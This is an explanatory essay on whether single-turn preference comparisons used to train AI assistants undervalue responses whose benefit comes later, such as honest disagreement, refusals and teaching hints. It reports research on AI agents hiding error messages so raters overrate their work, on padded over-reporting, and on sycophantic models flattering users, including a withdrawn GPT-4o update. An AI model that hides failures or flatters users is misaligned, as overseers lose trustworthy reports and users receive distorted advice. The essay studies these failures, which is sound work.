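# Do single-turn preference comparisons undervalue AI behaviour whose benefit comes later?

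## What a single-turn comparison records, and which benefits come later

Developers train and rank AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly by using people's preferences. In a single-turn comparison, a person reads one message and two responses to it, then picks the better response without seeing anything that follows. This method is attractive because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that what pleases a user in the moment can be a poor guide to what benefits them over time.

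Suppose a student types in a homework question: if a jacket costs $60 after a 25% discount, what did it cost before? In response A, the AI gives the answer, $80, with a line of working (60 ÷ 0.75). In response B, it points out that the 25% came off the old price, not the $60, and asks what share of the old price remains, without giving the answer.

The rater can see that neither response contains a mistake, that A completes the task and B does not, and that B asks for more effort. The rater cannot see whether the student has a test on Friday or just wants to get to bed, or whether the student will reply with the right answer or demand to be told it. Nor can the rater see whether the student can do the next percentage problem without help, which is what a teacher would most want to know. A response's delayed benefit is the part of its value to the user that arises after the rating. A later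 test score could be used to assess this benefit, and would be an outcome measure, meaning a measurement that does not rely on the user's opinion of the response. Asking the student to judge the response again after the test would give a hindsight rating.

### Who does the choosing

The best-documented choices come from paid annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess from the text alone what the customer had wanted. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

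Later efforts are larger and more formal. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons for the chip company NVIDIA from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and explained their rating in a sentence or two. Many pairs came at the end of a longer conversation, but the annotators judged only the last response.

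Annotators' choices depend partly on their employer's instructions. One set, Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), defined "helpful" only as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". NVIDIA's guidelines are many pages long, and several rules apply directly to responses like B. Annotators should generally prefer a response that corrects a false premise in the question. They should tick a box for an "unwarranted refusal", but must decide for themselves what is warranted. A response gets full marks for correctness if it completes the task, so B would probably score lower than A on correctness. However, annotators are allowed to assume that the conversation will continue, and to treat a clarifying question as sometimes the best response. They flag and skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and for unsafe content, so the dataset can teach a model little about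 when caution in those areas is worth having.

It is hard to say how closely this resembles practice inside the leading companies. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

ChatGPT also occasionally shows users two responses to their own question and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) notes that users know their own subject and purpose better than any contractor. But users don't have to read both responses, and some will click more or less at random. Users can also give a single response a thumbs up or thumbs down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used thumbs data as an extra training signal in an April 2025 update, and it looks at both thumbs and side-by-side choices when it tests a new model on a small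 group of users. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, stores the whole conversation when a user presses either thumb, and may train on it.

An annotator won't take the student's test, so they can only predict which response will help the student more. A student who compares the responses will take the test, but chooses a response beforehand and is also the person any flattery is aimed at. Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since this may encourage sycophancy, meaning agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts warrant.

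Public arenas are websites where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for one of them. The best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), shows the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that companies also enter unreleased models under codenames, so that votes can influence which version is released. The French government also runs an arena, and *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes on it by February 2026. Visitors to the French arena can keep talking to both models before they vote, so an arena vote is not always a single-turn comparison, and some voters have at least seen what a hint led to in the next few messages.

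### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is not yet a ranking, still less a way to train anything. The usual next step is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of A and B. If they are equal, B wins half the time. If B leads by one point, it has a 73% chance of winning, and if it leads by two, 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. If seven raters in ten prefer the direct answer to the jacket question, and there is no other evidence, the hint's fitted score is about 0.85 lower than the direct answer's.

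On a leaderboard, A and B are whole models, and each model gets one score from all its votes. Arena and compar:IA both rank models this way, and LMArena has published the code as *Arena-Rank*. In training, A and B are individual responses, and there are far too many possible responses for people to judge. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts the response's score as a single number, even if no human has rated that response.

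The formula is designed to use only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot establish that either response was good. Lambert likewise notes that the "chosen" answer in the data is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Developers also commonly reduce "slightly better" and "much better" to a plain win before training, so the strength of annotators' preferences is often lost.

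A comparison also doesn't record the reasons for a choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a rater choosing between two answers to a medical question. The choice doesn't show how much the rater valued caution and how much brevity. The reward model has to estimate such a weighting from many choices, and it combines everything into one number. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities that number combines. Delayed benefit can affect the number only to the extent that raters considered it when they chose, or that it correlates with something else they liked.

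Two methods then use these choices to train the assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually while keeping it fairly close to the model it started from (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). Direct preference optimisation uses the pairs themselves to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

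InstructGPT's training, like its ratings, covered only a single turn. In each episode, the model responded to a prompt, the reward model scored the response, and the episode ended before any later message could show whether a hint had helped.

### Alone, at once, and against a rival

People who complain about preference comparisons often run together three features of the method, and each can occur without the others.

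In a single-turn comparison, the rater judges a response without seeing what the user says next. Showing the rater more of the conversation fixes this, as compar:IA does when visitors keep chatting before they vote. But the vote still comes before any benefit that appears after the conversation, such as the student's result on Friday's test.

Raters also make the comparison immediately, before anyone knows the consequences. Immediate rating is the general name for any such judgment, whether it is a choice, a score or a thumbs up. A rater can still consider what a hint is likely to do for a student, but has to guess. Early in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, labelers marked whether each output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output.

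Finally, raters see each response next to an alternative. A hint that seems sensible by itself may seem like too little help next to a finished solution. The contrast could also favour a response, as when frank criticism looks better next to obvious flattery.

A thumbs up is an immediate judgment of a single response, with no alternative beside it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler signal, the heart that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand receives one. A reward model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. This happened without a second response on the screen to make the refusal look bad, so removing the comparison would not be enough to eliminate this kind of bias. Evidence from thumbs and hearts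 bears on the immediacy of comparisons, but not on the effect of showing two responses side by side.

### Three behaviours and three possible findings

Single-turn comparisons seem most likely to undervalue three kinds of response, because each tends to have an immediate drawback for the user and to bring any benefit only later.

Honest disagreement means telling users that their belief, plan or work is wrong or weaker than they think, because the evidence suggests it is. This causes some disappointment, but it may prevent a bad business plan from being funded.

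When an AI declines all or part of a request, the benefit, if any, is usually that some harm doesn't happen, which is hard to notice even afterwards. Some refusals protect only other people. A user who knew every consequence of such a refusal could still reasonably rate it low, so a low rating isn't evidence that the user overlooked a delayed benefit.

Letting a learner work out a problem means holding back some or all of the solution. Teachers call the better versions of this "scaffolding", where hints, questions and partial steps leave the learner some of the work. Response B is a small example.

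Disagreement, refusal and letting a student struggle help only in some cases. An assistant can disagree with a user who was right, and a refusal can deny someone harmless information that they needed. A student who gets nowhere with a hint for twenty minutes may learn less than one who reads a worked solution and understands it. Marking down such responses would not be a defect in the ratings. Single-turn comparisons undervalue these behaviours only if raters mark them down, or fail to reward them, in cases where they would have helped.

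A study could test this by having people choose immediately between pairs of responses that differ in one of these behaviours, then finding out which response helped the user more later, preferably with an outcome measure. For the jacket question, researchers could randomly give students either the answer or the hint, then test them all a week later on new problems. There are three possible findings.

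People may tend to choose the response that helps more later, in which case training on their choices would also improve later outcomes. Or their choices may carry no information about later benefit. Even then, a behaviour with a visible drawback and a delayed benefit will lose comparisons, because raters count only the drawback. Or people may regularly prefer the response that serves them worse later, in which case training harder on their choices would make later outcomes worse.

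Even if raters tend to prefer the response that is more useful later, single-turn comparisons could still undervalue that benefit. Raters might give it much too little weight, so that the more useful response loses whenever its rival is a bit more polished.

Much of the available evidence covers only half of this test. A study that finds people enjoy agreement, or dislike refusals, has measured only the immediate rating. Hindsight ratings partly cover the other half. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate their conversations with AI models and then to reconsider after related later events, such as a booking confirmation. When participants changed how much they trusted a response, they mostly lowered their rating. Eight people are too few to show how common such changes are, and the revised ratings are still opinions. There is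 also no reason to expect the same finding for all three behaviours or all raters. A teacher's choice between A and B on a student's behalf might well track what the student learns, even if the student's own choice does not.

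## How later benefit drops out of a comparison

Suppose we score both responses to the jacket question on one scale of value to the student. The direct answer is worth 0.8 immediately, because it finishes the homework, and nothing later. The hint is worth only 0.3 at first, but it adds 1.0 over the following week because the student can now do similar problems alone, for a total of 1.3. With these invented numbers, a rater who overlooks part of the later benefit can prefer the less valuable response.

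Raters can see most of the immediate value but have to guess the rest. If w is the share of the delayed benefit that a rater takes into account, the rater values the hint at 0.3 + (w × 1.0) and the answer at 0.8, and prefers the hint only if w is above 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these values into the probability that a rater votes for each response. Its input is the difference between the two values multiplied by 3, a factor that sets how reliably raters pick the response they value more.

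| w | Hint's value in the rater's eyes | Hint's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 18.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 28.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 81.8% |

Raters who count a fifth of the delayed benefit give the hint 28.9% of their votes, but would give it 81.8% if they counted all of the benefit.

The hint won't help every student. If half gain nothing later, its average delayed benefit falls to 0.5 and the two responses tie at a total value of 0.8. If only one student in five gains, the hint's total value averages 0.5, and raters who give the delayed benefit its full weight also choose the hint 28.9% of the time. So the same vote share can come from raters who neglect a large benefit or from raters who correctly expect a small one. Testing the students would distinguish these cases in a way that collecting more votes would not.

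### Guesses and hidden facts

A rater who wants to count delayed benefit has to predict it, so they score at best the response's foresight value, not the hindsight value that the student could judge after the test. People find such predictions hard even when they concern their own feelings, and an annotator has to predict what a stranger will learn. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, list some of the known reasons people mispredict their own feelings: they forget how well they adapt to events, overlook what else will be happening in their lives, and overrate external rewards such as income compared with activities they enjoy for their own sake. Prediction mistakes could overstate or understate the later benefit. For example, a teacher who thinks that struggle is always good for students will overrate hints. But a rater who leaves out later effects because they have no idea what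 those will be has set w to zero.

Some facts that would improve the rater's prediction already exist, but the rater can't see them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF learns in this situation. In their model, raters form a belief about what they can't observe and choose between options based on how good each would be on average if that belief were true. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns the value raters believe each option has instead of its real value, and then trains the assistant to maximise how good its work looks.

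Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that has to install two pieces of software while the rater sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the log normally shows an error. But the agent can add a command that hides error messages, and the log then looks just as it would if the agent had never tried the second installation. Unless raters are suspicious enough of a missing message, RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent makes raters overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's work, and gets a higher rating as a result.

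The opposite failure is overjustification, where the agent does worse work to look less bad. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, so an agent with distrustful raters learns to print a long report that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour with their supervisor going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters observe, any suboptimal policy that RLHF settles on must show at least one of these failures.

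In both examples, the hidden events happen before the rating. But the model covers whole sequences of events, so Friday's test can be a later event that the rater never observes. A smooth worked solution that leaves raters wrongly convinced that the student has understood would then be inflation. An assistant that adds a long defence of hints to its own hint, to win over impatient raters, would be overjustifying.

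Lang and colleagues show that developers can sometimes, but not always, correct for this by modelling what raters believe. When two outcomes look identical to the rater, comparisons measure only how much the rater values the mixture of the two, and collecting more comparisons cannot separate them. For example, a hint that will work may look exactly the same as one that will fail. In four small experiments with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it three times, once by luck.

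Lang and colleagues point out that raters who observed nothing would still give correct feedback on average if they knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. They consider this case unrealistic, but an experienced teacher who knows how often a certain kind of hint works is closer to it than an annotator who has never taught.

### What raters notice

Fluency and completeness are easier to check than later usefulness, and many raters don't read closely. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 online workers judge 1,000 pairs of responses, three workers to a pair. The software recorded what each worker read by blurring all the text except where they pointed the mouse. Workers skipped the later parts of responses more than the earlier parts. They returned to the prompt in only 26% of cases, and when they re-read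 a response, it was most often the one they later chose.

Annotators who skip text could undervalue a hint, because its value depends on how well it fits the student's mistake, and the evidence of that mistake is in the prompt. They could also miss a warning at the end of a long answer. But blurred text is tiresome to read, so the blurring may have made people skip more than annotators usually do.

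AI judges, which increasingly replace human raters, also seem to favour responses that offer answers over ones that ask for clarification. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an AI judge scored responses to prompts that didn't make clear what the user wanted. Responses that gave several possible answers averaged 8.48 out of 10, higher than responses that asked for clarification. The judge scored each response separately, so the preference didn't come from seeing the two kinds side by side.

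Easily noticed features can also favour caution. Lambert and Calandra argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models give too much credit to phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings. If raters reward responses that look cautious, a model may learn to produce them whether or not they prevent any harm.

A rater may also have no opinion about hints until asked for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that much of the feedback used in RLHF may not express a real preference. Survey respondents often answer questions on which they have no view, and people often form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses on a 100-point scale, and found 683 pairs in which one person had rated two nearly identical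 items. In 136 of these pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt and response were identical both times. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no underlying preference. Another 14 looked like preferences people had formed on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A hint could likewise seem like patient teaching or a refusal to help.

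These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and the ratings were scores for single responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also discuss an error that consistency checks cannot find, in which annotators faithfully apply different definitions of the same word. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. An annotator who always takes it to mean "finishes the task" would pass a consistency check but never reward a hint.

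### Users and hired annotators

Developers have more control over a hired annotator's w than over a user's. They can use guidelines to instruct annotators to reward candour or to think about what the user will need next. Annotators also don't have to do the homework or give up the business plan, so they feel less of the immediate downside.

Instructions don't give annotators the facts they lack, though. An annotator told to reward frank criticism still has to work out whether the business plan is bad. And if annotators learn to prefer hints in general, they will also prefer them for students who don't benefit from them.

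Users know their own situation better than other raters do, but they have to make the effort themselves, and they bring their own misconceptions to the judgment. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that a rater might prefer a response that agrees with a false belief because it may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the belief is false, or because the rater may share the belief. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, so they conjecture, but did not test, that training on such judgments produces more sycophantic models.

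The distinction matters in practice because learners already vote in large numbers, and many of them will be judging help with their own learning. Termignon and colleagues report that schools and universities use the French government's arena widely, and that science and education make up about a third of its prompts. In 2026, they expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through a national digital skills programme.

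### Whether the side-by-side format matters

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, review many experiments in which the preferred option changes depending on whether people judge the options together or one at a time. In one, students imagined hiring a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with good grades.

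Hsee and colleagues attribute this to how easy each quality is to judge in isolation. Students know what a good grade is, but not whether 70 programs is a lot, and a second candidate gives them something to measure it against. In another study, people who saw a single music dictionary would pay more for one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one. The effect disappears if people have the relevant knowledge from the start. In a study of CD players, the experimenters told some participants the range of sound distortion on the market, and in this group the ranking was the same whether people saw one player or both.

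So comparison can reveal a merit that people miss when they see an option alone, and the teaching value of a hint may be one. Few people could say how good a hint is by itself, but when it is next to a bare answer, they can easily see that only the hint leaves the student something to work out. However, participants could read the number of entries, while the result of Friday's test doesn't appear beside either response. A comparison can bring that result to mind only through some visible sign. The CD player study suggests that showing raters examples of good and poor hints beforehand could give the same benefit without a comparison.

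Comparison can also exaggerate differences, because raters see two responses while users normally get one. A difference that looks large side by side may be barely noticeable in use. Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Students who considered several sales figures together predicted that their happiness, on a nine-point scale, would be 3.3 if they sold 80 copies and 8.5 if they sold 240. Students who imagined only one of these outcomes predicted 7.1 for 80 copies and 7.9 for 240. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and replicated the poetry result. FORRT's register of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*.

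According to Hsee and Zhang, people exaggerate differences of degree but are much less likely to exaggerate differences of kind, such as the difference between selling some copies and selling none. If the same is true of AI responses, side-by-side raters will make too much of an extra example or a slightly more polished style, but not necessarily of the gap between an answer and a hint. A student who receives only the hint will still notice that the answer is missing.

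Results for AI judges are also mixed. On examples designed to mislead, *The Comparative Trap* (2024) reports that a judge was right 36% of the time when it compared two outputs and 52% of the time when it scored them separately. But *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) reports better results when the AI saw candidate answers together, and cites earlier work that found the same benefit with human annotators. On this evidence, the side-by-side format is unlikely to be the main reason delayed benefit is overlooked.

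### Judging the result or judging the decision

A rater could be judging what a response has delivered so far, or whether it was the right thing to do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turned these into two rival models of how people compare short stretches of behaviour. Most RLHF research assumes that people add up the rewards earned during each stretch, a total known as the partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable effects,

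regret = best value attainable at the start − (reward earned + best value still attainable at the end)

A car speeding towards a wall has a higher partial return than one that has escaped a crash with a scrape, because nothing bad has happened to the speeding car yet. But the scraped car has less regret, because it is now safe.

In the jacket question, the hint has a partial return of 0.3 and the answer has a partial return of 0.8. A rater who judges by partial return has a w of 0. Regret also includes the state in which the response leaves the student. The hint attains the best possible value, 1.3, so it has no regret, while the answer has a regret of 0.5. A rater who judges by regret has a w of 1.

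Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching participants a game in which a van gains and loses money as it crosses a grid to a destination. They then asked which of two short routes was better, and analysed 1,812 judgments from 50 people. On a measure of prediction error where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. So people took some account of where a route left the van. But they had learned the rules of the game and could see the destination on the map. The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true when people have less expertise.

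A single-turn comparison can therefore include a response's expected later benefit, if raters judge the decision. Developers can then train on the response's score without simulating the rest of the conversation. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what goes wrong when people judge decisions and developers treat their judgments as rewards. For one response to one prompt, this mistake should do little harm, because the response with the least regret also has the highest total value.

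If raters judge only what a response has delivered, nothing later in training accounts for the benefits they left out, because the episode normally ends with the response, as it did for InstructGPT. Knox and colleagues note that when each segment compared is a single step like this, the partial return is the immediate reward. Researchers normally use a discount factor to set how much future rewards count, but changing it would not alter any of these preferences.

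Even a rater who judges the decision has to assume something about what comes next. In the regret model, that assumption is the best possible continuation, so the hint is worth 1.3 only if the assistant also handles the student's next message well. If the assistant gives away the answer at the first complaint, much of the benefit may be lost, and a rater who sees only one turn cannot know whether that will happen.

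### Why more votes don't help

Some rating errors are random, and these tend to cancel out. If 30% of raters click without reading and the rest give delayed benefit its full weight, the hint's share of the votes falls from 81.8% to about 72%. It still wins, and collecting more votes will make that result clearer.

Raters share the error of a w of 0.2, so collecting more votes measures it more precisely without reducing it. With 100 votes, the hint's 28.9% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. With 10,000 votes, the margin is less than one point, but the figure is no closer to 81.8%.

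*Compare without Despair* (2024) reports that people's preferences become less consistent as two models' outputs become harder to tell apart. A hint and a full answer are easy to tell apart, so if most raters choose the answer, chance is unlikely to be the reason.

Errors that look random can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. The less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Developers therefore cannot count on inconsistency to average out, although these results don't establish that the consistent raters were right.

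### How training enlarges a consistent error

Using a reward model to favour some responses over others can turn a moderate bias into a nearly complete one. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the assistant writes N responses and the one with the highest reward model score is chosen. Suppose that half of the assistant's responses to the jacket question are hints, and that the reward model has learned the values of raters with a w of 0.2, so it gives every hint 0.5 and every answer 0.8. A hint is then chosen only if all N responses are hints, which happens about 6% of the time with four responses and 0.4% with eight. Users would almost never see a hint, even though nearly three in ten raters preferred it.

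Random error in the scores, by contrast, would not push the assistant towards the worse kind of response if the error were equally large for hints and answers. If the scores were pure noise, half of the selected responses would be hints, however large N was. If the scores were right on average, more than half would be hints. The winning response would have won partly by luck, so its score would exaggerate its quality. But if scores for one kind of response vary much more, that kind will supply more of the very highest scores, and a large N will favour it even if it is no better on average.

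Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analysed this process for sycophancy and extended the analysis to RLHF proper. In the idealised version of RLHF that theorists use, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × reward), where β is how strongly the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger β therefore strengthens whatever preference the reward contains, even a mistaken one. For an assistant that starts out giving hints half the time, a β of 3 reduces hints to 28.9% of responses, and a β of 10 reduces them to 4.7%. If the reward included the whole delayed benefit, the same two values would raise hints to 81.8% and 99.3%.

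Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. A behaviour becomes more common in training exactly when the responses that show it have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than the responses that don't. When β is small, this depends on which group has the higher average reward. When β is large, a few responses with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest and reverse the direction of the change. The size of the change also depends on how common the behaviour was before training. If a model almost never agreed with false claims, training has little to amplify.

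They then traced the reward back to the raters. Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, taken over comparisons between the two. This gives lopsided results a lot of influence. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant. The first nine contribute about 0.41 each and the tenth contributes about -4.6, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model will, on average, score correction higher. A majority preference for agreement in most comparisons is therefore not enough to make a model more sycophantic.

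To see how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, increasing N in best-of-N selection made the selected responses more sycophantic, while on the rest it made them more truthful.

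These results are evidence against the claim that preference training always rewards agreement. On most of these prompts, harder optimisation would have made the model more honest. But a model was more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before it, so the prompts that favoured agreement were enough to matter. Raters could also look up the answers to these questions, whereas they can't look up whether most business plans will work. And the theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

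Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They have not tested this correction, and it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement. In the jacket example, the equivalent is a penalty of 0.3 on direct answers, which would keep hints at half of all responses. But unlike agreement with a false belief, which is a mistake whoever the user is, a direct answer is often what the user needs, so a flat penalty on answers would preserve useless hints as well as good ones.

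## Honest disagreement and flattery: what people rate highly and what it does to them

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much raters reward agreement. The study used 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being picked. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters picked, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points.

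They then tested cases where agreeing with the user meant endorsing something false. For each of 266 misconceptions, they paired a response that explained the user's mistake with one that endorsed the misconception. The endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

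The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, although on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Without an explanation, the correction lost to the endorsement 95% of the time. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, though, and someone who does may be less impressed by a good explanation of why they are wrong.

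Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 responses reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured, including repeating a user's false claim about who wrote a poem. But this behaviour became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

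### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

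OpenAI's fuller account makes the cause less clear. The new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was one of several changes, which also included updates to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say whether that primary signal came from comparisons, so the episode is poor evidence that comparisons make models flatter people.

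The episode is better evidence that immediate ratings can fail as a safety check. OpenAI tested the model on users, relying partly on such ratings, and the results were positive enough that it released the model despite testers' doubts. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable. None of its release checks measured sycophancy at the time. It has since added some that do, and has committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when users react well.

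### How often the more agreeable response wins

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader assess both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time in validation tests. They applied it to three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes from the public website now called Arena) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values).

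The last column of the table covers only cases where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. It gives the share of cases in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Chosen response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
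| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is deserved. When users made valid factual claims, for instance, the gap in favour of agreement was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

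Chatbot Arena's 23-point gap is the most worrying number here, because in those cases the user needed correcting. It fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they judge responses to their own prompts, as Arena's visitors do. Arena voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high (a gap of 16.3 points, against 7.8 when they were low), while in HH-RLHF the gap was smaller when the stakes were high (2.9 points, against 12.5). However, the datasets differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues cannot say how much of the contrast comes from who did the judging. The datasets don't record what happened to users afterwards.

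### Advice about a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both what people thought of affirming advice and how it affected them. They first compared 11 leading models with humans and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had voted that they were, but the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average.

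Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being in one of four disputes like those on Reddit, and read a response that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. Participants then rated how far they were in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, and what they thought of the response or the AI. The table shows how much affirmation changed each rating, in points on a seven-point scale.

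| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, supposed author also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
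| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

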